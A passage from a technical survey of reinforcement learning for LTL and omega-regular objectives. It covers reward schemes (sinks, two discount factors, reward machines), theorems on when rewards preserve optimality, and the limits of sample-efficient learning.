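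To see why this works, fix a memoryless deterministic policy. The product then behaves as a finite Markov chain, which eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If the group contains an accepting transition, the run takes it infinitely often and so reaches $t$ with probability 1, however rare the transition is. If the group contains none, the run can no longer reach $t$. Write $a_\sigma$ for the probability that policy $\sigma$ satisfies the goal and $p_\sigma$ for the probability that it reaches $t$. They differ only because a run may take some accepting transitions on its way to a group that has none, and fall into $t$ early. A run with $k$ such transitions does so with probability $1-\zeta^k$, which is at most $k(1-\zeta)$. So if $f_\sigma$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters its final group,

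$$a_\sigma \;\le\; p_\sigma \;\le\; a_\sigma + (1-\zeta)\,f_\sigma.$$

There are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, and one of them is optimal. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best, and let $f_{\max}$ be the largest $f_\sigma$. Suppose that $(1-\zeta)f_{\max} < \delta$. Then for any suboptimal $\sigma$ and an optimal $\sigma^*$,

$$p_\sigma \;\le\; a_\sigma + (1-\zeta)f_{\max} \;<\; a_\sigma + \delta \;\le\; a_{\sigma^*} \;\le\; p_{\sigma^*}.$$

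Therefore, no suboptimal policy can maximize the probability of reaching $t$. For example, if $f_{\max} = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, any $\zeta$ above 0.9975 is enough. If some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works, because a policy reaches $t$ with probability 1 only if it can never end up in a group without accepting transitions.

Maximizing the reward now gives the right policy in both counterexamples. In the square, the agent goes once, observes where it is, jumps to the matching part of the automaton and rests. In the other environment, the safe action reaches $t$ with probability 1, while the gamble reaches it only with probability $p$.

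An experiment in the same paper shows that a learner can need a larger $\zeta$ than the theorem requires. The environment, "deferred", has 41 states and a single decision. Action $a$ leads down a chain of accepting transitions to a place with none, so it never satisfies the goal. Action $b$ always satisfies it, because its chain has no accepting transitions but ends where they recur forever. Hahn and colleagues trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of $\zeta$. For small $\zeta$, the learner estimated equal values for the two actions. Their software mixes evenly between actions with equal estimates, so the resulting policy satisfied the goal with probability 0.5. As $\zeta$ rose toward 1, that probability jumped to 1.

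Since $b$ always succeeds, every $\zeta$ gives the right ranking in theory, so the jump comes from numerical error in learning. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, action $a$ reaches $t$ with probability $1-\zeta^{20}$. At $\zeta = 0.5$ this probability is about 0.999999, a millionth below the value of $b$, so a learner whose estimates are off by a millionth may choose $a$, which always fails. At $\zeta = 0.99$ the probability is about 0.18, so the difference is easy to detect.

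High values of $\zeta$ slow learning down, because the agent takes an average of $1/(1-\zeta)$ accepting transitions before it is paid. At $\zeta = 0.9999$ that is 10,000. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, address this in a later paper by paying 1 at every accepting transition while keeping the sink, which now ends the run. Each accepting transition has the same chance $1-\zeta$ of ending it, so

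$$\Pr(\text{reach } t) = (1-\zeta)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of accepting transitions}].$$

The new expected reward is the old one multiplied by a constant, so it ranks all policies the same way, but the rewards arrive earlier. The total reward also varies more from run to run, since the number of rewards depends on when the sink ends the run. Dropping the sink and multiplying all later rewards by $\zeta$ after each accepting transition reduces this variation. A run with $n$ accepting transitions then earns $1 + \zeta + \dots + \zeta^{n-1}$, however many steps separate them.

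### Repair by two discount factors

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out a practical problem with undiscounted rewards. In a loop without accepting transitions, each state has the same value as the next, so any constant value fits what the learner observes. If Q-learning starts with all its estimates at 1, it may never lower them. A discount factor below 1 at every step forces the estimates in such a loop toward 0.

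Their reward is $1-\gamma_B$ in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor also depends on the state: it is $\gamma_B$ in accepting states and $\gamma$ elsewhere, where $\gamma$ is much closer to 1. As both approach 1, they must satisfy

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0.$$

Under this condition, the value of every policy converges to its probability of satisfying the goal. To see why, consider a policy that visits an accepting state, spends $n$ steps elsewhere, visits the accepting state again and continues in this way forever. Its value $v$ from the accepting state satisfies

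$$v = (1-\gamma_B) + \gamma_B\gamma^{n} v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 + n\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}}.$$

For any fixed $n$, the right-hand side tends to 1. The proof extends this to random return times by using their expected length. The delay before a run settles into visiting accepting states multiplies its return by about $\gamma^m$, which also tends to 1. A run that stops visiting accepting states after $k$ visits has return at most $1-\gamma_B^{k}$, which tends to 0. In the limit, successful runs therefore have return 1 and failed runs have return 0. Because there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, every optimal policy also maximizes the probability of success once $\gamma$ is above some threshold.

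In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$ and trained for 100,000 episodes. In one task, a robot on a grid had to reach a safe cell and remain there without touching an unsafe one. The robot sometimes slipped sideways, so the shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. Under the learned policy, it took a different route that almost surely avoided unsafe cells.

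With the same two discount factors, a policy that returns to an accepting state about every ten steps has a value of about 0.99. If it returns only every 1,000 steps, the value falls to about 0.5, although the policy still satisfies the goal with certainty. A policy that succeeds only 60% of the time, but then stays in accepting states, has a value of about 0.6, so the agent would choose it over the 1,000-step policy.

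The sink and the two discount factors are closely related because discounting by $\gamma_B$ has the same effect on expected reward as ending the run with probability $1-\gamma_B$. In a later paper, Hahn and colleagues show that adding an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$ to their scheme gives the two-discount method, with $\gamma_B = \zeta\gamma$. Here $\zeta$ makes the reward match the goal, and $\gamma$ only makes the learning algorithm converge. They note that some researchers use a fixed reward and a single constant discount factor, which is not technically correct but usually works in practice.

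### No discounted reward works for all dynamics

Both repairs guarantee that a good parameter exists for each environment, but an optimality-preserving translation needs a single reward and discount factor that work in every environment. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can do this, even for a goal as simple as $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$.

A numerical example shows the difficulty. The agent chooses between two actions at the start. The fast action reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it. The slow action begins a process that reaches the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. The slow process almost surely succeeds eventually, so it is the better choice for this goal. Suppose that arriving after $k$ steps is worth $\gamma^k$. The values are

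$$V_{\text{fast}} = 0.9\,\gamma, \qquad V_{\text{slow}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(0.999)^{k-1}(0.001) = \frac{0.001\,\gamma}{1-0.999\,\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the fast action has a value of about 0.89 and the slow action about 0.09, so the agent chooses the fast action and fails one time in ten. The slow action has the higher value only if $1-0.999\gamma < 0.001/0.9$, or $\gamma$ greater than about 0.99989.

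Even with $\gamma = 0.9999$, the agent still chooses the fast action if the slow process succeeds with probability 0.0001 per step, because the slow action's value is then only about 0.5. For any $\gamma$ close to 1, a success rate of $1-\gamma$ per step gives the slow action a value of about one half.

Perhaps a cleverer reward could fix this, for example by paying the agent to wait. The theorem rules out every such reward, including those that depend on the entire history. Take any discount factor $\gamma < 1$ and any bounded reward, rescaled so that each payment lies between 0 and 1. Let the fast action succeed with probability $p$, and let the slow process succeed with probability $q$ per step. The argument then has four steps:

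1. Consider the environment where $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. The fast action always reaches the goal and the slow one never does. Let $F$ be the return of the run that reaches the goal at once, and $W$ the return of the run that waits forever. If the reward preserves optimality, then $F \ge W + \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$.
2. Lower $p$ slightly below 1, so that $pF \ge W + \varepsilon/2$. The fast action is still worth at least $W + \varepsilon/2$, but it now sometimes fails.
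3. Choose a time $T$ so large that all rewards after it add up to less than $\varepsilon/4$. Then raise $q$ slightly above 0, keeping it so small that $qT/(1-\gamma) < \varepsilon/4$. The slow process leaves the waiting state before $T$ with probability at most $qT$, and no run can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it is still waiting at $T$, the run has earned exactly what waiting forever would have earned so far. The slow action is therefore worth less than $W + \varepsilon/2$.
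4. The fast action now has the higher expected reward, although it reaches the goal with probability $p < 1$ and the slow action reaches it with probability 1.

This argument keeps the reward fixed and varies only $p$ and $q$. Rewarding the agent for waiting doesn't help, because that reward must also lead to the right behavior in the environment where waiting never succeeds. An environment with a tiny $q$ behaves almost identically to that one over any period that matters to the discounted return. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof covers safety goals such as "never enter the nursery".

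This is consistent with the result of Bozkurt, Wang and their coauthors, because some discount factor works for each $p$ and $q$, but no single one works for all of them. The sink method isn't a counterexample either, because its objective is the undiscounted probability of reaching $t$. If a learner discounts that objective, as standard Q-learning does, the same problem arises.

### Why the threshold cannot be known in advance

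Even without discounting, the sink method needs a $\zeta$ that depends on the dynamics. Suppose that the goal is $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,g$ and that the agent can enter a loop where every transition is accepting. At each step there is a small probability $\varepsilon$ of falling out of the loop into a dead state. A second action leads to a permanent loop of accepting transitions with probability 0.9 and to the dead state otherwise. If $\varepsilon > 0$, the leaky loop satisfies the goal with probability 0, but it reaches the sink with probability

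$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\zeta = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 0.91, so the agent prefers certain failure to a 90% chance of success. The ranking becomes correct once $\zeta$ exceeds about 0.991. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $\zeta$ must exceed about 0.99999.

No finite amount of observation can rule out every possible leak, though more data can rule out larger ones. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, an agent that spends 1,000 steps in the loop will see no leak 99.9% of the time. The distinction matters because if there is no leak, the loop satisfies the goal with probability 1 and is the best choice. Finite data also can't rule out an arbitrarily small gap $\delta$ between the best and next-best policies, the other quantity in the proof. For example, two policies may succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.90001.

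Alur and colleagues observe that the thresholds for both the sink and the two discount factors depend on the transition probabilities, and that users of the sink method just pick a large default value. *Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a software tool for training agents on omega-regular goals. The tool includes several reward schemes, and the paper warns that one of them may produce suboptimal policies. For the others, it guarantees that maximizing the expected return also maximizes the probability of satisfying the goal, but if a scheme has a threshold, this holds only when the user's parameters are above it.

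More recent theorems for discounted reward have the same form. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* proves that, for rewards that depend on a counter, there exist a reward bound and a discount factor under which the optimal policy maximizes the probability of success. It describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses long-run average reward instead of discounting, and reports that this was more effective than discounted methods in tasks that continue without resets.

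### Discounting the goal itself

Another response is to change the goal so that a discounted reward can express it exactly. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version of LTL in which each temporal operator has a discount factor $\lambda < 1$ and each run gets a score between 0 and 1:

- $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\, p$ scores $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first becomes true at step $n$, and 0 if it never does.
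- $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\, p$ scores $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails.
- "Or" takes the larger of two scores, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts the score from 1.

The value of a policy is its expected score. If all the operators share the same $\lambda$, a finite reward machine can compute the score exactly. For $\mathsf{G}_\lambda\, p$, it pays $1-\lambda$ at every step until $p$ fails and nothing afterwards. The discounted total is

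$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\lambda^t(1-\lambda) = 1-\lambda^n.$$

For $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\, p$, the machine gives zero reward until $p$ becomes true and $1-\lambda$ at every step from then on. If $p$ first becomes true at step $n$, the discounted sum is $\lambda^n$. To handle "or", the machine runs the machines for both parts and tracks how far one is ahead. Once the lead exceeds the most reward the other could still add, it drops the one that is behind. Alur and colleagues prove that this requires only finitely many memory states.

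The return now equals the score on every run, so the proxy and the target agree for every policy and all transition probabilities, with no threshold to choose. Learning is also easier because later events affect the score less. With $\lambda = 0.99$, anything that happens after about 460 steps changes the score by at most 0.01, so a learner can stop there. The paper uses such a cutoff to prove that an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, which no algorithm can do for ordinary LTL.

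But a policy that is optimal for the discounted goal may be poor for the original. In the example with the fast and slow actions, $\mathsf{F}_{0.99}\,\textit{goal}$ gives them the same values as before, 0.89 and 0.09, so the fast action is now the correct choice even though it fails more often. This makes sense for a delivery that loses value with time, but not if the designer only cares whether the package arrives. Under the discounted safety goal $\mathsf{G}_{0.99}\neg\textit{nursery}$, a run that enters the nursery at step 1,000 scores 0.99996, almost as much as one that never enters it.

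Discounting can give a contradictory specification a sensible-looking score. No run satisfies "$p$ is always true and $p$ is eventually false" in ordinary LTL. In the discounted version, a run that keeps $p$ true for $k$ steps and then makes it false scores the smaller of $1-\lambda^k$ and $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, an agent that can control $p$ gets the highest score, about 0.5, by keeping $p$ true for 69 steps and then making it false.

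The exact translation also fails when operators have different discount factors, because the best policy may then need unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues give an example in which, after a random initial delay, the agent chooses how long to stay in one state before moving to another. The formula rewards both a long stay that starts early and reaching the second state soon, and these two scores shrink at different rates during the delay. If the discount factors are 0.8 and 0.9, the agent should stay for about 7 steps after no delay and about 23 steps after a delay of 20. The delay can be arbitrarily long, so a finite memory cannot always record it. A policy with finite memory can still come as close to the optimum as the designer wants.

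## Exact translation to long-run average reward, and what can be learned from it

No discounted reward expresses "eventually reach the goal" for all dynamics, because a success that comes late enough adds almost nothing to the return. Long-run average reward doesn't have this problem. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives 0 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. A run that reaches the goal at step 1,000,000 has an average of 1, since a finite stretch of zeros doesn't affect the limit. Runs that never reach it have an average of 0, so the expected average is the probability of success.

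In the earlier example, the fast action now has a value of 0.9 and the slow action has a value of 1, however small the slow action's chance of success at each step. For a safety goal such as "never enter the nursery", the machine gives a reward of 1 until the agent enters and 0 afterwards. In both cases the proxy equals the target for every policy, whatever the transition probabilities, and the designer has no parameter to choose.

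This doesn't work for "visit $g$ infinitely often", because no single event determines whether a run succeeds. Giving a reward of 1 at each visit still favors frequent visits over certain success, as it did with discounting.

### Rewards with too little memory

For some goals, no memoryless reward guarantees that every optimal policy succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Le and colleagues, which introduced the petrol-station goal, proves this with a two-state environment. A car on the road can stay there or drive to the station, and from the station it can only return to the road. The goal is to visit the station exactly once. Let $r$ be the reward for staying on the road. Every successful car visits once and then stays on the road forever, so its long-run average reward is $r$, regardless of the reward for the visit. A car that never visits also has an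 average of $r$. If a successful policy is optimal for the reward, then never visiting is optimal too, although it always fails the goal. The environment is deterministic, so the result holds even if the designer knows the dynamics completely.

The goal in that example depends on a single visit, but Le and colleagues show that memoryless rewards also fail for goals that ignore any finite part of a run. Suppose a robot should use a charger infinitely often. It can try to dock, which puts it on a charger forever with probability $p$ and otherwise breaks the robot. Or it can patrol, passing a second charger with probability $q$ at each step. If $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, only docking achieves the goal, so a step at the dock must give a higher reward than a step on patrol. If $p$ is instead slightly below 1 and $q$ slightly above 0, patrolling succeeds with probability 1 and docking sometimes fails.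 But the average rewards barely change, so docking still has the higher average reward.

A machine with memory can avoid this, provided that it can record the right things. The simplest kind reads only the labels of the states. A designer could write such a machine once and use it in any environment, but Alur and colleagues prove that none works for $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,b$. Their argument, for rewards between 0 and 1, goes as follows:

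1. If $b$ is true at every step, a machine with finite memory ends up repeating a cycle of memory states. The same happens if $b$ is never true. An environment can offer the agent a choice between two such runs, so every always-$b$ cycle must have a higher average reward than every never-$b$ cycle. There are finitely many cycles, so the difference is at least some $\varepsilon > 0$.
2. Now let the environment take the machine around a never-$b$ cycle $m$ times, produce one $b$, bring the machine back to where it started and repeat. This run satisfies the goal. As $m$ grows, its average reward can exceed that of the never-$b$ cycle by only a vanishing amount.
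3. Offer the agent a choice between this run and a gamble that leads to an always-$b$ cycle with probability slightly below 1 and to a dead state otherwise. For large $m$, the gamble has the higher average reward, although it sometimes fails and the other run never does.

For example, suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 per step when $b$ is always true and 0.5 per step when it never is. If $b$ is true at every tenth step, the average may be as low as 0.55, so the agent prefers a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time. For any such machine, there is an environment where visits are rarer than it was built to handle. Le and colleagues show that a machine can succeed if the designer builds it for a particular set of states and actions, even without knowing the transition probabilities, which Alur and colleagues had left as an open question.

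### Components in which the agent can stay

Their machine works on the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton. An end component is a set of product states, with one or more allowed actions in each, where the allowed actions never lead out of the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. With probability 1, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component. If one of those actions had even a 1% chance of leaving the set, an agent that took it infinitely often would almost surely leave the set infinitely often too.

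An end component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state that the run should visit infinitely often and no state that it should visit only finitely often. With probability 1, a run satisfies the goal exactly when the end component it settles into is accepting.

Giving a reward of 1 in every state of an accepting end component can reward failure. Suppose an agent's goal is to charge infinitely often. At home it can wait or go to the charger, and at the charger it can only return home. Home and charger together form an accepting end component, so an agent that waits at home forever would receive a reward of 1 at every step and never charge.

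Le and colleagues therefore use simple components, which allow only one action in each state. In this example, the simple accepting component allows "go" at home and "return" at the charger. An agent that keeps to a simple accepting component has no choices left, so it visits every state in the component infinitely often, including an accepting one. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. To find it, we pick a state with more than one allowed action, keep one that starts a path to an accepting state without first returning to the state we picked, and delete the others. We then delete any states the agent can no longer reach, and repeat until each state has one action.

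Suppose for now that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The designer makes a numbered list of simple accepting components that together include every state found in any such component, and assigns each of these states to the lowest-numbered component that contains it. The machine tracks the automaton's state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in a listed component. If the agent takes an action there other than the one assigned by the state's component, the reward is 0 forever after. Because of the numbering, an agent that follows the assigned actions can switch between overlapping components only by moving to a lower-numbered one, so it eventually stops switching. The machine needs only one more memory state than the automaton.

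### Recording which transitions have occurred

A designer who doesn't know which transitions are possible can't list the components in advance, since a loop that looks permanent may have a small leak. In the general construction, the machine also stores the set $E$ of product transitions that have occurred so far, and a flag that starts up. At each step:

1. The machine works out which simple accepting components would exist if $E$ contained every possible transition.
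2. It pays 1 if the flag is up and the agent is in one of these components, and 0 otherwise.
3. If the agent departs from the assigned action through a transition already in $E$, the flag goes down. It goes up again whenever a new transition occurs.

There are only finitely many transitions, so $E$ eventually stops growing. Rewards given by mistake before then don't affect the long-run average.

In the petrol-station example, the machine gives a reward of 0 at first. Once the car has visited the station, returned to the road and stayed there for a step, the machine has recorded a loop that satisfies the goal, and it gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the car stays on the road. A second visit takes the automaton to a state from which success is impossible, so the reward is 0 from then on. A car that never visits the station also stays in a loop, but that loop is not accepting, so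 the reward stays 0.

This machine also handles the leaky loop, where the sink method chose correctly only if $\zeta$ was high enough for the size of the leak. It may give a reward of 1 per step for a million steps in the loop, but after the leak it gives 0 forever, so the long-run average is 0. The alternative, which succeeds 90% of the time, has an average of 0.9.

### Why the translation is robust

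Write $J_{\text{spec}}(\pi)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ satisfies the goal and $J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$ for its long-run average reward from this machine. The proof rests on two inequalities, which hold for all dynamics:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{spec}}(\pi) \ \text{ for every } \pi, \qquad\quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ there is a } \pi' \text{ with } J_{\text{spec}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{avg}}(\pi').$$

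Every run has an average of either 0 or 1. If the average is 1, the agent stays forever in what looks like an accepting component, given the transitions in $E$. It takes each of the component's actions infinitely often, so every possible outcome of those actions almost surely occurs and enters $E$. The component is therefore real, and the run satisfies the goal, which gives the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand inequality, let $\pi'$ copy $\pi$ until it enters a real simple accepting component, and then take the assigned actions forever. Almost every successful run of $\pi$ enters such a component, and from there $\pi'$ earns an average of 1. Constructing $\pi'$ requires knowing which transitions are possible, but the proof only needs $\pi'$ to exist.

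Together, the inequalities imply that the best average reward equals the best probability of success. If $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, then

$$J_{\text{spec}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \max J_{\text{avg}} - \varepsilon \;=\; \max J_{\text{spec}} - \varepsilon.$$

The translation is therefore robust as well as optimality-preserving. The loss on the target is never larger than the loss on the proxy, whatever the dynamics. This is stronger than robustness requires, since the definition allows the tolerance to be smaller in some environments than in others.

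The two values can still differ for policies far from the optimum, so the reward identifies the best policies but does not rank all the others correctly. Suppose two accepting loops share a state and the agent alternates between them forever. It satisfies the goal with certainty, but it repeatedly takes an action other than the one assigned to the shared state, so it earns nothing once both loops are in $E$.

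The machine is also very large because it needs a separate memory state for every possible set $E$. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 200 conceivable transitions and therefore $2^{200}$ (about $10^{60}$) sets, even before the automaton adds more. A program can store only the current set, but a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each combination of state and memory can't cover every combination. Knowing which transitions are possible shrinks the machine to about the size of the automaton, and Le and colleagues describe a way to build it in polynomial time.

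### Fragile objectives

Alur and colleagues also prove that some robust translations are impossible. This is compatible with the result here because their theorem concerns the objective that the specification is translated into. They call an objective robust if the best policy for a slightly inaccurate model of the environment is always nearly optimal in the real one. Discounted reward is robust, but safety goals are not.

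To see why, suppose that an agent can stay where it is, which is always safe, or leave, which always ends in disaster. A slightly inaccurate model gives staying a one-in-a-million risk of disaster at each step, and leaving a one-in-a-million chance of reaching permanent safety. In the model, staying forever almost surely ends in disaster, so the best policy is to leave at once, which always fails in the real environment. But with discounted reward, a reward of 1 per safe step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error only lowers the value of staying from 100 to about 99.99.

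Suppose a robust translation turned this safety goal into a discounted reward. If the model were sufficiently accurate, the policy that maximizes the discounted reward in the model would nearly maximize it in reality, and so would be nearly as safe as possible there. But that policy must also be the safest one in the model, so it must leave, which contradicts its being nearly as safe as possible in reality. This contradiction rules out a robust translation from safety to any robust objective. The theorem allows the translation to alter the environment, as long as each step of the altered environment uses at most one step of the real one. The argument extends to any fixed number of steps, but Alur and colleagues leave the unbounded case open.

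Average reward is as fragile as safety, so Le and colleagues' translation isn't a counterexample. In the example, staying has an average reward of 1 in reality and 0 in the model. An exact translation of a fragile goal must produce a fragile objective, so an agent that tries to learn from samples faces the same difficulty.

### No sample bound for infinite horizons

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the goal and the size of the environment, but not on the transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward. Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety goals, using two environments that a learner can't tell apart.

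In both environments, an agent can stay in room 1 or move permanently to room 2. In environment $M_1$, room 1 is safe and room 2 carries a small risk $q$ of disaster at each step. In $M_2$, the risks are swapped. The best policy in each environment has a value of 1. Any policy whose value in $M_1$ is within $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of the best must stay in room 1 forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In $M_2$, the same policy meets disaster with at least that probability, so no policy is nearly optimal in both.

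Suppose an algorithm needs $N$ samples to be right 90% of the time, and let $q = 1/(100N)$. With probability at least 0.99 the algorithm sees no disaster, and its data then look the same in $M_1$ as in $M_2$. To keep its guarantee in both environments, it would have to respond to disaster-free data with a policy suited to $M_1$ and with one suited to $M_2$, each at least 89% of the time. This is impossible because no policy suits both. So there is no PAC algorithm for safety goals, and because safety goals translate exactly into average reward, there is none for average reward either.

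Yang and colleagues show that an LTL goal has a PAC algorithm exactly when some fixed number of initial steps always decides whether a run succeeds. "Stay safe for 100 steps" qualifies, but "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal" don't. For qualifying goals, learning reduces to maximizing a reward over a finite horizon, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

To show that all other goals fail, they prove that each has a repeating pattern whose verdict can change at any time. For $\mathsf{F}\,h$, a run that keeps avoiding $h$ fails, but one visit to $h$ after any number of steps makes it succeed. For $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,g$, a run that keeps visiting $g$ succeeds, but if it stops visiting at any point it fails. Yang and colleagues build two environments around this pattern. The agent goes around a loop, and at one point chooses between two actions. One leaves for a good outcome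 with probability $p$, the other leaves for a bad outcome with probability $p$, and the second environment swaps them. Until the learner sees an exit, it can do no better than guess, so in one of the environments it is wrong at least half the time. The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$, and therefore

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

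For $\delta = 0.1$, this requires about 1,600 samples if $p = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. As $p$ approaches 0, the bound grows without limit.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on an environment of this kind. For the method with two discount factors, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best probability of success. For each $p$, this proportion rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but the number needed to reach 90% grew steeply as $p$ fell. A user who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell how likely the learned policy is to be this close to the best.

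Some knowledge of the environment removes the obstacle. Suppose the user knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If an action can lead out of a loop, the chance of taking it 459 times without leaving the loop is below 1%. PAC algorithms for LTL exist when the learner is given such a minimum probability or the set of possible transitions.

### Optimal from some point on

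A learner without such knowledge can still be right eventually. Le and colleagues show this by solving a series of discounted problems. In a finite MDP, some memoryless policy is optimal for every discount factor above a threshold. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it also has the best possible average reward. The threshold depends on the unknown dynamics, so the algorithm keeps raising the discount factor. At stage $k$ it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

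$$\gamma_k = 1-\frac1k, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \frac1k, \qquad \delta_k = \frac1{k^2}.$$

The expected number of failed stages is at most $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots \approx 1.64$, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

The remaining stages eventually return policies that are exactly optimal. Because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, the best average reward exceeds the next best by some gap $\Delta > 0$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)$ times a policy's discounted value approaches its average reward. Once the two differ by at most $\Delta/4$ for every such policy, and $\varepsilon_k$ is also at most $\Delta/4$, any policy within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best discounted value has an average reward less than $\Delta$ below the best, so it must be optimal.

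Applying this to the product with their reward machine gives an algorithm that learns any omega-regular goal in the limit. Alur and colleagues had listed as an open problem whether such an algorithm exists for LTL. The result is consistent with the impossibility of PAC learning because the stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the dynamics, and the learner can't detect when it has passed that stage. The paper includes no experiments.

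Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, apply the same idea without converting the goal to rewards. The goal is to reach a set of target states. At stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_k = 2^{-k}$. It simulates the environment, builds a partial model, merges each end component into a single state, and then calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target from each state. Without the merging, two states that lead only to each other could both keep an upper bound of 1 forever, because each bound would be calculated from the other.

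The required accuracy and failure probability at stage $k$ are also $2^{-k}$. Once $p_k$ falls below the true minimum probability, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Once the accuracy is finer than the gap between the best and next-best policies, that guarantee implies exact optimality. If $D$ is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one state and action, the gap is at least

$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\,2^{-2|S|}.$$

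With 10 states, 2 actions and $D = 10$, this is about $10^{-58}$, which the algorithm's accuracy reaches only at stage 193. In practice the policies improved much sooner. On nine standard benchmarks, their quality settled at a median of stage 2. One of these benchmarks is uninformative because no policy can reach its target. On another, a version of the dining philosophers problem, the learner had a good, stable policy from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds needed to confirm its quality only began to converge around stage 16.

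Le and colleagues' theorem states that the values of the policies converge and that, with probability 1, every policy after some stage is exactly optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues credit them with only the first result and describe their own guarantee as stronger. The newer paper adds an implementation and a bound, in terms of the environment's own probabilities, on the stage after which every policy is optimal.

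### Losses during learning

An algorithm that is optimal in the limit may perform badly for a long time first. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead bound the total loss over $K$ training episodes. If $v^*$ is the best probability of success and $v_k$ is that of the policy used in episode $k$, the total is

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v^* - v_k).$$

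They prove that, with high probability, this total loss grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the average loss per episode tends to 0. For example, if the total were $10\sqrt K$, the average would be 0.1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.01 after a million.

Their algorithm needs a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, so the impossibility results don't apply. It uses this bound to learn which transitions are possible, and from those it finds the accepting end components of the product. The goal then becomes reaching one of these components while avoiding the rest. In each episode, the agent follows the policy that would do best under the most favorable transition probabilities consistent with its data, which leads it to try options it knows little about. An attempt to reach the target might never end, so each episode has a deadline, and the share of episodes that miss it provably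 shrinks toward 0.

A user can stop training once the bound on average loss is small enough, which isn't possible if the algorithm is only optimal in the limit. But the constants can be enormous. With 10 states and a minimum probability of 0.1, the proof's bound on episode length is trillions of steps at ordinary confidence levels. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that an algorithm with low regret can still use suboptimal policies infinitely often. For example, it could use a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and its total loss over $K$ episodes would still be at most $\sqrt K$.

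### Learning without resets

These learning algorithms can return the agent to its starting state, but a robot that patrols a building or a controller that runs a factory may have to learn in one uninterrupted run. Kazemi and colleagues develop an average-reward method for such tasks that needs no model of the environment. It uses differential Q-learning, which estimates the best long-run reward rate and the relative values of actions.

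This algorithm is guaranteed to converge in communicating MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Without that property, an agent may enter a region with a low reward rate and never be able to leave or learn what it missed. Even if the environment is communicating, its product with an automaton may not be. In the automaton for $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,a$ described earlier, an agent that jumps too soon reaches a dead end in the automaton, though it can still go anywhere in the environment.

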